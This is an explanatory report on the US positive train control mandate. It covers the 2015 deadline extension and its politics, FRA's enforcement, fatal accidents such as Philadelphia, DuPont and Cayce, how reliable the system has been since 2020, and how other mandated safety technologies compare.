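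The effects would have reached far beyond the railroads. Water utilities warned they could run short of the chemicals they use to disinfect drinking water, and Feinberg told senators that chlorine would have to go by truck. Fertilizer makers said farmers might not get enough ammonia for spring planting, and two rail unions warned that thousands of their members could lose work. The American Chemistry Council, which represents chemical companies, estimated that a one-month shutdown would eliminate at least 700,000 jobs, according to ASIS International's *A Deadline Derailment*. *All aboard after Congress votes to avert threatened train shutdown* (Morris, 2015) reported the council's forecast that the economy would shrink by 2.6%. The council wanted an extension, so these are best read as worst-case figures, though a long shutdown would certainly have been costly.

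### Was it a bluff?

The railroads had good reasons not to carry out the threat. They would have lost revenue and perhaps lost some customers permanently, and a train without PTC would have been no more dangerous on 1 January than the day before. Senator Dianne Feinstein accused them of making "hostages of America's passenger rail services and chemical shippers." She also found it offensive that railroads called running without PTC too dangerous only when they might face full liability for an accident.

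On the other hand, public commuter railroads gave similar warnings. The head of Chicago's Metra said its trains would have to stop. These agencies also wanted more time, but they had no shareholders to protect, and their lawyers and insurers would have had the same concerns about running trains illegally. Some agencies might well have stopped service.

The 2008 law left Congress with a poor choice, because the harshest consequence of missing the 2015 deadline would have fallen on commuters and water utilities. Congress could learn what would happen only by keeping the deadline and taking that risk. It also had to decide early, because railroads said they needed weeks to clear toxic cargo from the network. The committee therefore treated the end of October as the practical deadline.

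### What lobbying achieved

Railroads spent $316 million on lobbying between 2008 and 2015 and gave more than $24 million to congressional campaigns, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Lobbying undercuts deadline for train safety* (2015). The lobbying total covers all the industry's issues, so the share spent on PTC is unknown. Reuters counted almost $113 million of lobbying in 2015 by railroads, shippers, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and others, but that total also covers other issues, and only about $25 million of it came from railroads and their allies.

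The industry started lobbying early. On a 2009 investor call, an analyst asked Norfolk Southern's chief executive what the company could do "in terms of lobbying" about the PTC rule. The chief executive answered that rail executives were working to "educate members of Congress." The Intercept (2015) reported the exchange and found that the freight railroads' association had hired two former senators, Trent Lott and John Breaux, to lobby on PTC. The association had also hired Kathryn Higgins, formerly of the NTSB, which had long pressed for train control.

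Lobbying may explain how generous the extension was, but it does not explain why Congress granted one. FRA, GAO and the Obama administration had all asked for some flexibility, and by the autumn of 2015 no large freight railroad could comply.

In July 2015 the Senate had passed a stricter bill, which required the Secretary of Transportation to approve or reject each railroad's schedule and barred any date later than 2018 for installing and switching on PTC. According to Morris, Senator Barbara Boxer of California wanted extensions of one year at a time, but reportedly gave up that demand in return for Feinberg's confirmation as head of FRA. The final law gave every railroad three more years automatically and allowed up to two more after that.

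Thune, Senator Bill Nelson and Representatives Bill Shuster and Peter DeFazio negotiated the final version. Reuters reported that the four had received $1.2 million from the rail industry over their careers. They attached the extension to a short-term highway funding bill that Congress had to pass. Both chambers approved it by voice vote in the last week of October, so there is no record of how each member voted. President Obama signed it on 29 October, two months before the deadline and less than six months after an Amtrak derailment in Philadelphia that PTC would have prevented.

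### What the 2015 law required

The Positive Train Control Enforcement and Implementation Act gave each railroad 90 days to submit a new plan. The plan had to state how much equipment the railroad would install and how many employees it would train by the end of each year, and when it would acquire any radio frequencies it still needed. FRA could now fine a railroad for missing those yearly targets, without waiting for the final deadline.

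A railroad that wanted time beyond 2018 had to meet further conditions, which the U.S. Code sets out.

| Condition | What the railroad had to show |
|---|---|
| Hardware | All PTC equipment installed by the end of 2018 |
| Spectrum | All necessary radio frequencies acquired by the end of 2018 |
| Training | Required training completed for staff wherever PTC was already running |
| Live testing, Class I railroads and Amtrak | PTC in use or in demonstration on most of the required territories or route miles |
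| Live testing, other railroads | A demonstration under way on at least one territory, or other criteria set by FRA |
| Plan | A schedule for finishing as soon as practicable, and by the end of 2020 at the latest |
| Promise | Written certification that the railroad would comply by its new date |

FRA had 90 days to decide on each request and had to point out any shortcomings within the first 45 days. If a railroad met the conditions, FRA had to approve the extension, but it could not extend any railroad's deadline past 2020.

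Congress combined the two approaches that railroads had been arguing about. Of the 27 railroads that told GAO in 2015 that they supported an extension, 14, including all four of the largest freight companies, wanted the same new date for everyone. Nine wanted case-by-case decisions, and only three favored a general extension followed by individual ones, which is close to what Congress passed.

The law also made it less risky to switch PTC on early. Trains normally face restrictions that slow them when their PTC fails. Congress suspended these restrictions until a year after the last Class I railroad finished implementing PTC, provided that trains ran at least as safely as they had before PTC. This removed much of the disadvantage of finishing before competitors. Congress also let railroads begin using PTC in phases before full certification, as FRA had requested in 2012.

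### The FAST Act weakened FRA's hand

In November 2015 Feinberg told a railroad conference, "Do not aim for 2020." But the Fixing America's Surface Transportation (FAST) Act, which became law on 4 December, barred FRA from demanding a plan that ended in 2018, so a railroad could now submit a schedule with 2020 as its only completion date.

The FAST Act also took away FRA's power to approve or reject the new plans. FRA could send a plan back if it left out required information, such as the yearly equipment totals, but not because the totals were too low. Railroads therefore set the targets that FRA would later enforce against them, which gave them a reason to choose easy ones.

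These changes made 2018 a checkpoint for most railroads rather than a deadline for finishing. The conditions for passing that checkpoint stayed the same, and FRA could still fine railroads that missed their own targets.

### How FRA enforced the new law

FRA used that power sparingly. In June and July 2017 it sent 14 notices of probable violation, its first since the 2008 Act. Seven went to railroads that had missed their 2016 targets for installing equipment, and seven to railroads that had filed their annual reports late. By February 2018, 12 of the 14 had paid or agreed to pay.

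Many more railroads had missed their equipment targets than received notices. FRA sent letters of concern about the missed targets to at least a dozen railroads, including Amtrak, BNSF and CSX. Its PTC penalties from 2017 to July 2019 totaled nearly $400,000, according to GAO. That is about $3 for every $100,000 the industry expected to spend on installation.

Most of the pressure took other forms. FRA wrote to state transportation departments and governors about commuter railroads that were behind schedule, which brought the problem to the people who controlled those railroads' budgets. It also required quarterly progress reports and published them on its website. The reports gave FRA the information that GAO had criticized it in 2015 for lacking, and they let anyone see which railroads were late and what they still had to do.

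In December 2017 Transportation Secretary Elaine Chao wrote to all Class I and passenger railroads about the coming deadline. Over the next ten weeks, FRA's leaders met the executives and engineers of all 41 railroads under the mandate. The agency held group sessions in 2018 and 2019 to explain the conditions for an extension and what counted as a finished system. Six of the eight railroads that GAO interviewed in 2019 were happy with how FRA communicated.

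GAO was less satisfied with how FRA used its staff. In 2018 it had recommended that FRA focus its resources on the riskiest cases, but FRA planned to meet with all 72 small tenant railroads in 2019 instead of using its data to identify the ones that were struggling. Railroads also complained that FRA had not explained what it would do to a railroad that was late because of another one. FRA's administrator did say publicly that railroads missing the final deadline should face the maximum fine.

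### From four railroads to all of them

With 15 months to go, 12 railroads had installed all their equipment, but another 12 had installed less than half, according to *Background*, a U.S. Department of Transportation summary of progress in late 2017. Reyes told Congress in February 2018 that few railroads, if any, would finish completely that year.

| Date | Progress |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2017 | PTC running on 45% of freight railroads' required miles and 24% of passenger railroads' |
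| 31 December 2018 | Four railroads completely finished, and 36 with extensions |
| 31 March 2019 | Still four finished, and six more running PTC on all their own track |
| 29 December 2020 | PTC running on all 57,536 required route miles |

Railroads with extensions had installed all the required equipment by the end of 2018, but at many of them testing was much less advanced than installation. In March 2019, 19 railroads were running demonstrations with ordinary trains. The five Class I railroads in that group had reached 86% of their route miles on average, and the commuter railroads 39%. Another 11 commuter and small freight railroads had not yet moved from field testing to demonstrations. They had presumably qualified for extra time under the substitute criteria that Congress let FRA set for smaller railroads.

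FRA was also flexible about what counted as finished. Railroads needed certification, but FRA generally accepted a conditional certificate, which let a railroad run PTC while it dealt with remaining questions about its safety plan. By March 2019 FRA had conditionally certified 13 systems, and 23 railroads were due to submit safety plans over the following year. Reviews took 11 months on average, so if FRA had insisted on unconditional approval, some of those railroads would probably have missed the deadline because of paperwork. The deadline held partly because of this flexibility, but PTC was in fact running on all the required track at the end of 2020.

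### Was 2020 just a more realistic date?

The best evidence for this explanation predates the extension. In 2015 the four largest freight railroads already expected to finish by the end of 2020, though CSX and Norfolk Southern expected to need all of that time. Several railroads also told GAO that moving the deadline would not change their schedules, because the technical work would take just as long.

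CSX and Norfolk Southern may have chosen 2020 for their forecasts because they expected Congress to allow it. A Senate committee approved a bill in March 2015 that would have extended the deadline to the end of 2020, and GAO did its interviews after that.

The largest railroads' forecasts also became more reliable. Before 2015, their dates kept slipping while suppliers worked on the back office server and other unfinished parts. In February 2018, FRA still expected BNSF and Union Pacific to have PTC running by the end of the year on all of their own track that required it, close to what the railroads had forecast in 2015. Software problems continued into 2019, but by then engineers were mostly fixing a system that had already been built.

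The 2020 deadline was realistic, but railroads could still have missed it. Many of the smaller railroads that had forecast finishing in 2018 did not, but they had two more years before the deadline. By 2019, nearly all the unfinished railroads planned to finish in the last three months of 2020, which left almost no time for another delay. Their dates would probably have been more spread out if they had depended only on the technical work. The legal deadline therefore seems to have influenced when railroads finished, even though it could not have made the technology ready in 2015.

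### Did the conditions speed things up?

The strongest evidence that the requirements for an extension sped up the work comes from the railroads that were furthest behind. Twelve railroads had less than half their equipment in September 2017, but 15 months later they had everything they needed for an extension. Without the extension, they would have been in violation from 1 January 2019. Progress was much slower on work that the law did not require by then, such as making host and tenant railroads' systems work together.

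Part of this pattern would have appeared anyway, because railroads have to install equipment before they can test it. Federal grants announced in May 2017 had also just helped some of the commuter railroads. The conditions probably sped up the slowest railroads, but it is impossible to say by how much.

They also changed what a railroad could gain from another delay. By late 2015 the freight industry had already spent $6 billion on PTC and expected to spend another $4 billion, yet it still lobbied for more time. Having spent the money did not make railroads want to finish quickly, although it may explain why they asked Congress for an extension rather than repeal. After 2018 railroads had bought and installed the hardware, so waiting could no longer postpone that cost. The remaining work was mostly software, testing and coordination, and a company that stopped then would have owned an expensive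 system it could not use.

The politics had also changed. In 2015 all seven Class I railroads were going to be late, and together they could threaten to disrupt the whole economy. By 2020 a railroad that missed the deadline would have been one of a few, and would have had to explain to Congress why others in the same position had finished. FRA could also fine a few late railroads far more easily than 40.

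### Pressure after crashes

Public anger about crashes is a weaker explanation for why the second deadline held, because the first deadline failed despite it. The Philadelphia derailment drew national attention to the missing technology in May 2015, but Congress still extended the deadline that October. Thune said the crash had put a "real spotlight" on the delay, but public attention could not get an unfinished system working by December.

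Pressure may have been more useful once railroads could respond to it. Another Amtrak train derailed in Washington State in December 2017, the month of Chao's letter and the start of FRA's meetings with railroad executives. Reyes referred to recent passenger accidents when describing that work to Congress. FRA had already sent its violation notices by then, so it did not need a crash to begin enforcement. But the meetings came at the start of the year when the slowest railroads had to install more than half of their equipment, and a commuter railroad asking its state for money in early 2018 would have had an easier case to make than in 2012.

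## What harm did the delay do, and has the system worked since 2020?

After the original deadline of 31 December 2015, at least nine people died in accidents that federal officials say positive train control (PTC) would have prevented. More had died in such accidents before the deadline, when even a railroad on schedule might not have had PTC running. The system now starts normally on nearly every trip. Its effect on safety is hard to measure because main-line collisions had become rare before railroads finished installing it.

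### Philadelphia, seven months before the deadline

On 12 May 2015 an Amtrak train entered a curve at Frankford Junction in Philadelphia at 106 mph, more than twice the 50 mph limit, and derailed. Eight passengers died and 185 other people went to hospital. According to the NTSB's *Derailment of Amtrak Passenger Train 188* (2016), the engineer had been following radio calls about a nearby train with a shattered windshield. He probably thought he had already passed the curve.

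The Christian Science Monitor's *Amtrak crash* reported that Amtrak had installed its transponder system on that stretch but was still testing it. Amtrak switched PTC on there in December 2015, in time for the original deadline, so the extension Congress passed that October did not contribute to these deaths. An earlier deadline, such as the one in Senators Feinstein and Boxer's bill, might have prevented them.

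Older equipment might also have prevented the Frankford Junction derailment. After a 1990 accident in Boston, Amtrak and the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) identified ten curves between Boston and Washington where a speeding train could derail. Amtrak changed the cab signals there so that the equipment would brake any train whose engineer failed to slow to 45 mph. At Frankford Junction, only westbound trains had this protection, because they approached at up to 110 mph and a train was likely to overturn at 98. Eastbound trains had an 80 mph limit before the curve, and Amtrak assumed that engineers would obey it. The train that derailed was going 106 mph. Sideways force in a curve grows with the square of the speed, so it was about 17% greater than at 98 mph. Amtrak changed the eastbound signals after the derailment.

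### DuPont and Cayce

The accident near DuPont, Washington, is the clearest case of harm from the extension. On 18 December 2017, an Amtrak train making the first regular passenger trip on a new route took a 30 mph curve at 78 mph and fell from a bridge onto a highway. Three passengers died. The PTC equipment was on the line but not operating, according to Fortune's *Technology Could Have Prevented Deadly Amtrak Derailment, NTSB Says* (2018). Under the original deadline, the railroads could not have legally carried passengers there without working PTC, so they would have had to finish the system or postpone the service.

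PTC was only one of the missing protections. NTSB's *Testimony on Amtrak* (2019) describes an engineer who had qualified on the route two days earlier and was driving it unsupervised with passengers for the first time. Amtrak planned to require crews to call out warnings before the curve, but only from January, weeks after service began. The 2015 FAST Act had required passenger railroads to plan for places where the speed limit dropped by more than 20 mph, but FRA did not ask them to update those plans for new routes. The NTSB also found that the failure of the train's cars, an older design that did not meet current safety standards, directly caused the three deaths.

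Installation work contributed to the next fatal accident. On 4 February 2018, near Cayce, South Carolina, CSX had switched off the signals on about 23 miles of line for a few days to install PTC components, and PTC was not yet working there. A freight crew left a switch set for a storage track but told the dispatcher they had set it back to the main line. An Amtrak train ran through the switch at 57 mph and hit the parked freight train, killing the Amtrak engineer and conductor. The ordinary signals would have detected the switch's position and stopped the train, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Collision of Amtrak Train P09103 and CSX Train F77703*.

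Blaming the delay for Cayce is only partly fair. If CSX had finished by 2015, it would have switched off signals earlier, and a crew could have made the same mistake. Two Union Pacific freight trains had collided in similar circumstances at Granger, Wyoming, in March 2016.

Nine days after the Cayce collision, the NTSB urged FRA to order that, where signals were off and a crew had reported resetting a switch, the next train approach slowly enough to stop. FRA instead drafted an advisory asking railroads to adopt good practice. In April 2024, a CSX train near Folkston, Georgia, reached a wrongly set switch at 39 mph while the signals were off for upgrades, and hit a parked train. Three crew members went to hospital. NTSB's *CSX Transportation Head-on Train Collision* (2025) found that CSX still had no rule requiring restricted speed in those conditions. Three days after the Folkston collision,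 CSX told its crews to follow one.

FRA listed three more fatal accidents in 2018 as preventable by PTC, according to *Railroads dramatically reduced collisions in decades leading up to PTC implementation* (DiVito, 2021). The table shows them alongside the better-known cases.

| Accident | Deaths | What happened | Would finishing by the end of 2015 have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia, May 2015 | 8 | Train took a curve too fast | No, it came before the deadline |
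| DuPont, Washington, December 2017 | 3 | Train took a curve too fast | Almost certainly |
| Cayce, South Carolina, February 2018 | 2 | Train ran through a wrongly set switch | Probably, though the risk might have come earlier |
| Truxton, Arizona, June 2018 | 1 | Rear-end collision | Doubtful |
| Near Cheyenne, Wyoming, October 2018 | 2 | Rear-end collision | Yes, if FRA's classification is right |
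| Estill, South Carolina, November 2018 | 1 | Train hit a welder | Yes, if FRA's classification is right |

Truxton is a doubtful case because FRA administrator Ron Batory later gave it as an example of what future versions of PTC should be able to prevent. The trains collided at restricted speed, where PTC does much less. If Truxton is excluded, eight deaths remain from the five accidents after the deadline.

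FRA valued each death avoided at $6 million, so nine deaths come to $54 million. Injuries and damage would add to that, but the total would still be small compared with the $14 billion the railroads spent.

### The count of 22 accidents

In September 2018 the NTSB's chairman gave a House subcommittee a much larger count of 22 PTC-preventable accidents since the 2008 Act, with 29 deaths, more than 500 injuries and over $190 million in property damage (Sumwalt, 2018, *The State of Positive Train Control Implementation in the United States*). The count included investigations that were still open.

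Sumwalt's statement seven months earlier, at the February hearing where FRA's chief counsel also testified, gave the same number of accidents but only 23 deaths. It counted only completed investigations, and DuPont and Cayce were still open, so adding them should have raised the number of accidents to at least 24. The NTSB may have changed what it included, or one of the totals may be wrong. The death counts are easier to reconcile, since DuPont and Cayce account for five of the six added deaths.

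Most of these deaths came before the original deadline. The two statements name four fatal accidents from that period, which together killed 17 people: two in Red Oak, Iowa, three in Goodwell, Oklahoma, four in the Bronx, New York, and eight in Philadelphia. The overall count therefore covers deaths attributed to the lack of PTC at any time after October 2008, including years when no railroad was required to have it running, and should not be treated as the number of deaths caused by missing the deadline.

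Calling an accident preventable also assumes that PTC was working on both the train and the track, with correct data about the switch, speed limit or work zone. Systems sometimes fail, and the mandate did not cover all track. The NTSB's list includes a train that hit the post at the end of a track in Hoboken, New Jersey, in 2011. FRA has excused passenger railroads from installing PTC on such tracks inside terminals, so finishing the mandate on time might not have stopped that accident.

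Two similar crashes came after the deadline. One at Hoboken in September 2016 killed one person and injured 110, and one in Brooklyn in January 2017 injured 108. Both engineers had severe, undiagnosed sleep apnea. The NTSB accepted that PTC was hard to install in terminals and asked FRA to require another technology that would stop a train before the end of the track.

### Fewer collisions before PTC was complete

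FRA recorded 244 main-line collisions in 1975, 100 in 1985 and 77 in 1995. The number was still 79 in 2005, then fell to 19 in 2015, when most railroads had little or no PTC in use. Batory credited better training and certification of engineers, stricter operating discipline, smaller crews and the end of written train orders.

Preliminary figures for 2020 show only four collisions. That fall is too large to be luck. If collisions happened independently at an average of 19 a year, a year with four or fewer would occur about once in 26,000 years. PTC was spreading across the network at the time, but the pandemic was also cutting traffic, and older safety efforts continued. PTC probably caused some of the fall, though we can't tell how much from these totals.

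A proper evaluation would compare accidents per million train-miles on the same lines before and after railroads switched PTC on, counting only the kinds of accident that PTC can prevent. It would also track lines without PTC over the same years to account for other improvements. In December 2025, five years after the system was complete, the Transportation Research Board's *Impact of Positive Train Control* proposed a $150,000 study of PTC's safety benefits on passenger railroads. The board had not yet chosen anyone to do the study.

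### What 232 accidents can and cannot show

Researchers at the University of Alberta made the nearest attempt in *Enhancing Canadian Railway Safety* (Rad, Soltaninejad and colleagues, 2024). To learn what Canada could expect from its own planned version of train control, they analyzed 10,598 accidents and incidents from FRA's records for 2018 to 2022. PTC was in effect in 232 of them, or 2.2%.

Whether the raw split is strong evidence for PTC depends on how much traffic ran under the system, and the researchers gave no traffic figures. The table shows how the comparison changes with the amount of traffic under PTC.

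| Share of train-miles run under PTC | Accident rate under PTC, compared with the rate without it |
|---|---|
| 2.2% | The same |
| 10% | One-fifth |
| 50% | One forty-fifth |

Even with the right share of train-miles, this would not be a fair test. The records include accidents from coupling cars too fast and from switching movements, many of which happen in rail yards, while PTC mainly covers main lines. The share of traffic under PTC also grew quickly between 2018 and 2020.

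Rad and colleagues mostly compared each cause's share of accidents, rather than accident rates. Human error made up a smaller share of the accidents with PTC in effect, and mechanical and electrical failures made up a larger one. An effective system would produce this shift, but the larger share does not mean that equipment failed more often. Suppose a railroad has 40 accidents from human error, 30 from equipment and 30 from track. If PTC prevents half of the human-error accidents, equipment's share rises from 30% to 37.5% with no increase in equipment failures. The researchers described the work as ongoing and said they needed to read the individual accident reports.

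### How often the system fails

In 2023, PTC failed to start on about 236 passenger trains and 894 freight trains, according to an October 2024 rule proposal from the Federal Railroad Administration. That is about three trains a day nationwide. Chicago alone handles around 1,200 trains a day, so the national rate must be below three in 1,000. These figures do not include trains whose PTC started normally but failed or had to be switched off during the trip.

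Railroads also voluntarily told FRA about eight wider outages in 2023, each of which kept several trains from starting PTC. An outage can begin in a dispatching computer or another connected system and spread from a host railroad to most of its tenants. Two commuter railroads said their recent outages lasted about two hours.

PTC startup failures became more disruptive after 2022. Expecting early problems, FRA let a train run at reduced speed until the end of that year if PTC failed to start. Since then, such a train has generally had to stay where it is, which can strand passengers. FRA proposed to let these trains run for 24 hours under the speed limits that already apply when PTC fails during a trip, and after that only at restricted speed. The railroads supported the proposal, but rail unions worried that it might lead companies to put off repairs.

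A working PTC system can also stop or slow a train unnecessarily. In *Positive Train Control (PTC) Reliability, Availability, and Maintainability (RAM) Study*, Vieira, Brosseau and colleagues (2026) built tools to measure the resulting disruption and tried them on data from real operations. They concluded that the effect on railroads could be significant. Their project ran from September 2018 to November 2021, mostly before PTC was in full operation, so it is a poor guide to how reliable PTC is now.

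The opposite fault is more dangerous. According to Safety+Health, FRA has warned railroads that a design problem in the connection between PTC and the brakes of locomotives and cab cars could let someone disable PTC.

### What crews reported

Railroad workers can report close calls to NASA in confidence. For *Positive Train Control (PTC) Study* (Hooey, Marfise and colleagues, 2021), analysts picked out reports in which PTC was the main cause of the problem and telephoned the people who had sent them. Forty agreed to answer up to 45 questions about the event, their training, earlier failures and how they used PTC.

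The researchers found four areas that FRA and the railroads should look into: training, screens and alerts, crews' acceptance of PTC, and mismatches between PTC and the crew's paperwork. Crews receive temporary speed limits both on paper and through the computer. If a limit is on paper but missing from the computer, PTC will not enforce it, and an engineer who has come to rely on the screen may miss it too.

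Everyone interviewed had already reported a PTC problem and worked for a railroad that had joined the program. The study helps identify what can go wrong, but it cannot show how often problems occur.

### Restricted speed and other gaps

FRA's most recent warning, issued in September 2026, concerns trains moving at restricted speed. *Safety Advisory 2026-01; Restricted Speed* (2026) lists seven collisions between February 2024 and May 2026 in which crews appear to have disobeyed the restricted speed rule or a related signal. One of them, in December 2025, injured passengers and crew. FRA did not say which of the seven happened on track with PTC.

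PTC in restricted mode does not detect a standing train or a wrongly set switch, so the crew has to see the obstacle and stop in time. Five of the seven trains were going 20 mph or slower when they hit something, a speed PTC would have allowed in this mode. The other two were going 27 and 30 mph.

If we ignore reaction time, a train that could safely travel at 20 mph with 1,000 feet of clear view could travel at only 10 mph with 250 feet. FRA fears that some crews treat the speed limit on the screen as the safe speed. If they do, PTC may have made this kind of accident slightly more likely while preventing others, but seven preliminary investigations are too few to establish that.

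Track workers are another group that PTC only partly protects. In April 2016, on a line where PTC was operating, an Amtrak train hit a backhoe near Philadelphia and killed two workers, according to Planetizen's *Loss of 'Situational Awareness' Caused Fatal Amtrak #188 Crash*. PTC can stop a train at the edge of a work zone only if the railroad has closed the track to trains, but Amtrak had let trains run at full speed past the crew. After another worker died while acting as a lookout, the NTSB asked FRA to ban lookouts where PTC is available, according to Trains' *NTSB calls on FRA, Amtrak to take advantage of PTC safety features*.

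### Train control failures abroad

Countries that adopted automatic train control earlier have still had disasters on lines equipped with it. In April 2005 a commuter train at Amagasaki, Japan, took a 70 km/h curve at about 116 km/h, and 107 people died. The line had an automatic stop system, but it did not enforce the limit on that curve. In July 2013 a train near Santiago de Compostela, Spain, entered an 80 km/h curve at about 179 km/h, and around 80 people died. Europe's modern train control system covered most of the new line but ended before the curve, and the operator had switched it off on that type of train. The older system still in use did not enforce the curve's limit.

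The July 2011 collision near Wenzhou, China, exposed a weakness closer to one in PTC. Lightning damaged trackside signaling equipment, which then showed an occupied stretch of track as clear because of a design flaw. One high-speed train ran into another, killing 40 people, although both trains had automatic protection. Most American PTC depends on older track circuits in much the same way.

### Would a faster rollout have been less reliable?

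Some evidence supports the claim that haste would have made PTC less reliable. If railroads had switched on unfinished software to meet the 2015 deadline, defects like the two that had recently halted live demonstrations could have affected the whole network. The finished system had outages in 2023 even though railroads had five more years to complete it.

But an unreliable PTC system would not necessarily have been less safe than none, because crews on most lines still have the ordinary signals when it shuts down. If a hurried version had worked on nine trips in ten, and had failed no more often on dangerous trips than on others, it would still have prevented about nine in ten of the accidents that a perfect version would have prevented. Many of its faults would have delayed trains without endangering them. The serious risk would have come from faults that let a train pass a danger point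 while the crew trusted the computer to stop it, and extra testing is most valuable for finding those.

The argument also applies to some railroads more than others. Amtrak met the 2015 deadline on its own track in the Northeast with a system it had used for years. The freight railroads had better reason to ask for time to test, because their shared system was much less mature.

Both groups could have made trains safer without waiting for PTC. Amtrak could have changed the eastbound signals at Frankford Junction in the 1990s, when it changed the westbound ones. At DuPont, the railroads could have waited to carry passengers until PTC was working. At Cayce, CSX could have required trains to approach hand-set switches slowly while the signals were off.

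## Have other mandated safety technologies also run late?

Missed deadlines are common when a law requires technology that nobody has finished building. Of four other American mandates, only the one for aircraft position broadcasting took effect on its original date. The 1970 limits on car emissions took full effect five to six years late, although by the original year most new cars had the main invention needed to meet them. The other two mandates, on scanning sea containers and detecting impaired drivers, have achieved little. Canada never required automatic train control and still has very little of it.

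| Case | Legal date | Technology at the time | Who could grant more time | What happened | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car emission limits (1970 law) | 1975 models; 1976 for nitrogen oxides | Experimental | Environmental regulator, for one year; then Congress | Catalysts in most new cars in 1975; full limits in 1980–81 | Catalysts are standard |
| Aircraft position broadcasting (2010 rule) | 1 January 2020 | Tested, with equipment standards published | Aviation regulator | Date held, with limited exemptions | In force |
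| Container scanning (2007 law) | 1 July 2012 | Scanners existed, but not a workable system for every port | Secretary of Homeland Security, two years at a time | Repeated postponement | Still law, but not carried out |
| Impaired-driving detection (2021 law) | Government rule by 15 November 2024 | In research | Secretary of Transportation, for up to three years | No rule | No rule and no timeline |
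| Train control in Canada | None; government target of 2030 | In full use in the United States from 2020 | No legal date to extend | Studies and consultation | Draft rules expected in 2026 or 2027 |

### Cars got catalysts before they met the limits

The 1970 Clean Air Act amendments required 1975 cars to emit at least 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (mostly unburned fuel) than the 1970 limits allowed. A similar cut in nitrogen oxides was due a year later. Congress let carmakers choose the equipment to meet these limits. Most of them needed a catalytic converter, which passes the exhaust over metals such as platinum to turn pollutants into less harmful gases.

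The catalytic converter was not ready in 1972. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had data from 500 test cars, and only one met the limits, according to the D.C. Circuit's *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973). No car had yet covered the 50,000 miles for which it would have to keep meeting the limits. The industry was partly to blame. In 1969 the Justice Department had accused the four largest carmakers of conspiring to delay emission controls. A consent decree then barred the companies from sharing research on the subject. Vinsel points out in *Establishing the State of the Art* that this left a shortage of information just when regulators needed it.

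Congress let the head of the EPA suspend the limits for one year only. The suspension was allowed only if the companies had tried in good faith, the technology was unavailable, the public interest required the delay, and a National Academy of Sciences study was consistent with the companies' case. Henry Ford II said the timetable would force the "suspension of most U.S. automotive operations," according to Time's *Environment*. Railroads gave a similar warning in 2015. EPA administrator William Ruckelshaus refused the extra year in May 1972. In February 1973 the court told the agency to reconsider, reasoning that wrongly refusing more time could do greater harm than wrongly granting it.

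Ruckelshaus granted the one-year delay in April 1973 but set interim limits. His decision, printed in the Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (1973), made the limits strict enough in California, about a tenth of the national market, to require catalysts on all 1975 passenger cars sold there. In the rest of the country, the interim limits on hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide were about half the 1974 ones, and he thought most models could meet them without catalysts. He worried that parts shortages and assembly defects could stop production if companies put a new device on every car at once, so he had them start in California, where they could learn on a smaller scale. According to White's *The auto pollution muddle* (1973), all sides promptly condemned the compromise.

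Carmakers then went much further than Ruckelshaus had required. About 81% of new cars in the 1975 model year had a catalyst, according to the National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006). One likely reason is that the engine adjustments of earlier years had made cars drive badly and use more fuel. Lead in gasoline also damages catalysts, a problem carmakers could not solve alone, so from 1974 the EPA's rules required unleaded fuel in cars that had them, according to *Policy Evolution Under the Clean Air Act*.

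The deadlines for the full limits kept moving back. Hearings on another suspension revealed that the new catalysts produced sulfuric acid, and the White House (1975) cited this when it proposed changing the limits. In 1977 Congress postponed the hydrocarbon limit to 1980 and the other two to 1981, and relaxed the nitrogen oxide limit from 0.4 to 1.0 grams per mile. Even so, cars on the road are now 99% cleaner than in 1970, according to Resilience's *How California's war on smog and its ambitious car pollution rules* (2026).

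### Aircraft owners met their date

Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast Out (ADS-B Out) equipment broadcasts an aircraft's GPS position about once a second, so controllers can follow the aircraft more precisely than with radar. In May 2010 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a rule requiring the equipment from 1 January 2020 in most of the airspace where aircraft already needed a transponder.

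The FAA tested the system in Alaska for years and published the equipment standards in December 2009, before it issued the rule. Manufacturers knew what to build, and owners had almost ten years to buy it. The agency also took responsibility for the ground stations that receive the broadcasts and had the basic network in place in 2014. It offered some owners of small aircraft a $500 rebate.

The FAA could have postponed the date by changing its own rule, but it kept the date and made a narrow exception for airliners whose GPS receivers were not always accurate enough. Their operators could keep using those receivers until the end of 2024 if they had installed the broadcasting equipment and filed a plan to upgrade the receivers. An owner who did not install the equipment could still fly outside the restricted airspace, or ask controllers before each flight for permission to fly in it. The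 FAA could enforce the rule against one aircraft at a time without stopping air traffic.

### Containers and the endless extension

In 2007 Congress set a deadline of 1 July 2012 for foreign ports to scan every container bound for the United States, using both imaging and radiation detection, before loading it onto a ship. Customs officials tried full scanning at six ports, could not achieve it, and cut the program to one port. In October 2009 GAO asked them to assess whether scanning every container was feasible, but by early 2012 they had not done so.

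Janet Napolitano, then Secretary of Homeland Security, told senators about 30 months before the deadline that meeting it would require "technologies that do not currently exist" and the redesign of many ports, FreightWaves reported. In 2012 ports were scanning less than half a percent of the roughly 10 million containers shipped to the United States each year, those that officials had singled out as high-risk, according to Physics Today's *US misses deadline for scanning of imported cargo* (2012). If Napolitano had enforced the deadline, the law would have shut out almost all the others.

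The U.S. Code allows the Secretary to extend the deadline by two years and to renew the extension two years at a time. The Secretary only has to certify that at least two conditions from a list exist. According to FreightWaves' *DHS waives deadline for 100% box scans*, Napolitano's May 2012 letter to Congress cited harm to trade and a lack of space at foreign ports. Her successor, Jeh Johnson, extended the deadline again in 2014 and called compliance "highly improbable," according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Maritime cargo scanning mandate extended*. PolicyRisk shows that the requirement was still in the Code in April 2026.

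These extensions avoided a trade crisis, but the law did not require any progress in return. An extension is justified by obstacles, so the less a port has done, the easier it is to justify more time. Under the 2015 train control law, by contrast, railroads had to install their equipment to qualify for the last two years of extra time.

### A detector that would stop too many sober drivers

The 2021 infrastructure law gave the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) three years to require new cars to detect an impaired driver and prevent or limit driving. The system has to work passively, without the driver blowing into a tube or doing anything else. Crashes involving a driver over the legal alcohol limit killed 12,429 people in 2023, far more than die in the kinds of accidents that positive train control prevents.

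The government and carmakers had been developing alcohol sensors together since 2008. Yet NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), a February report to Congress, found that no car in production could passively measure whether a driver was over the limit. Cameras that monitor a driver's eyes and face are becoming common, but most are designed to detect drowsiness or distraction.

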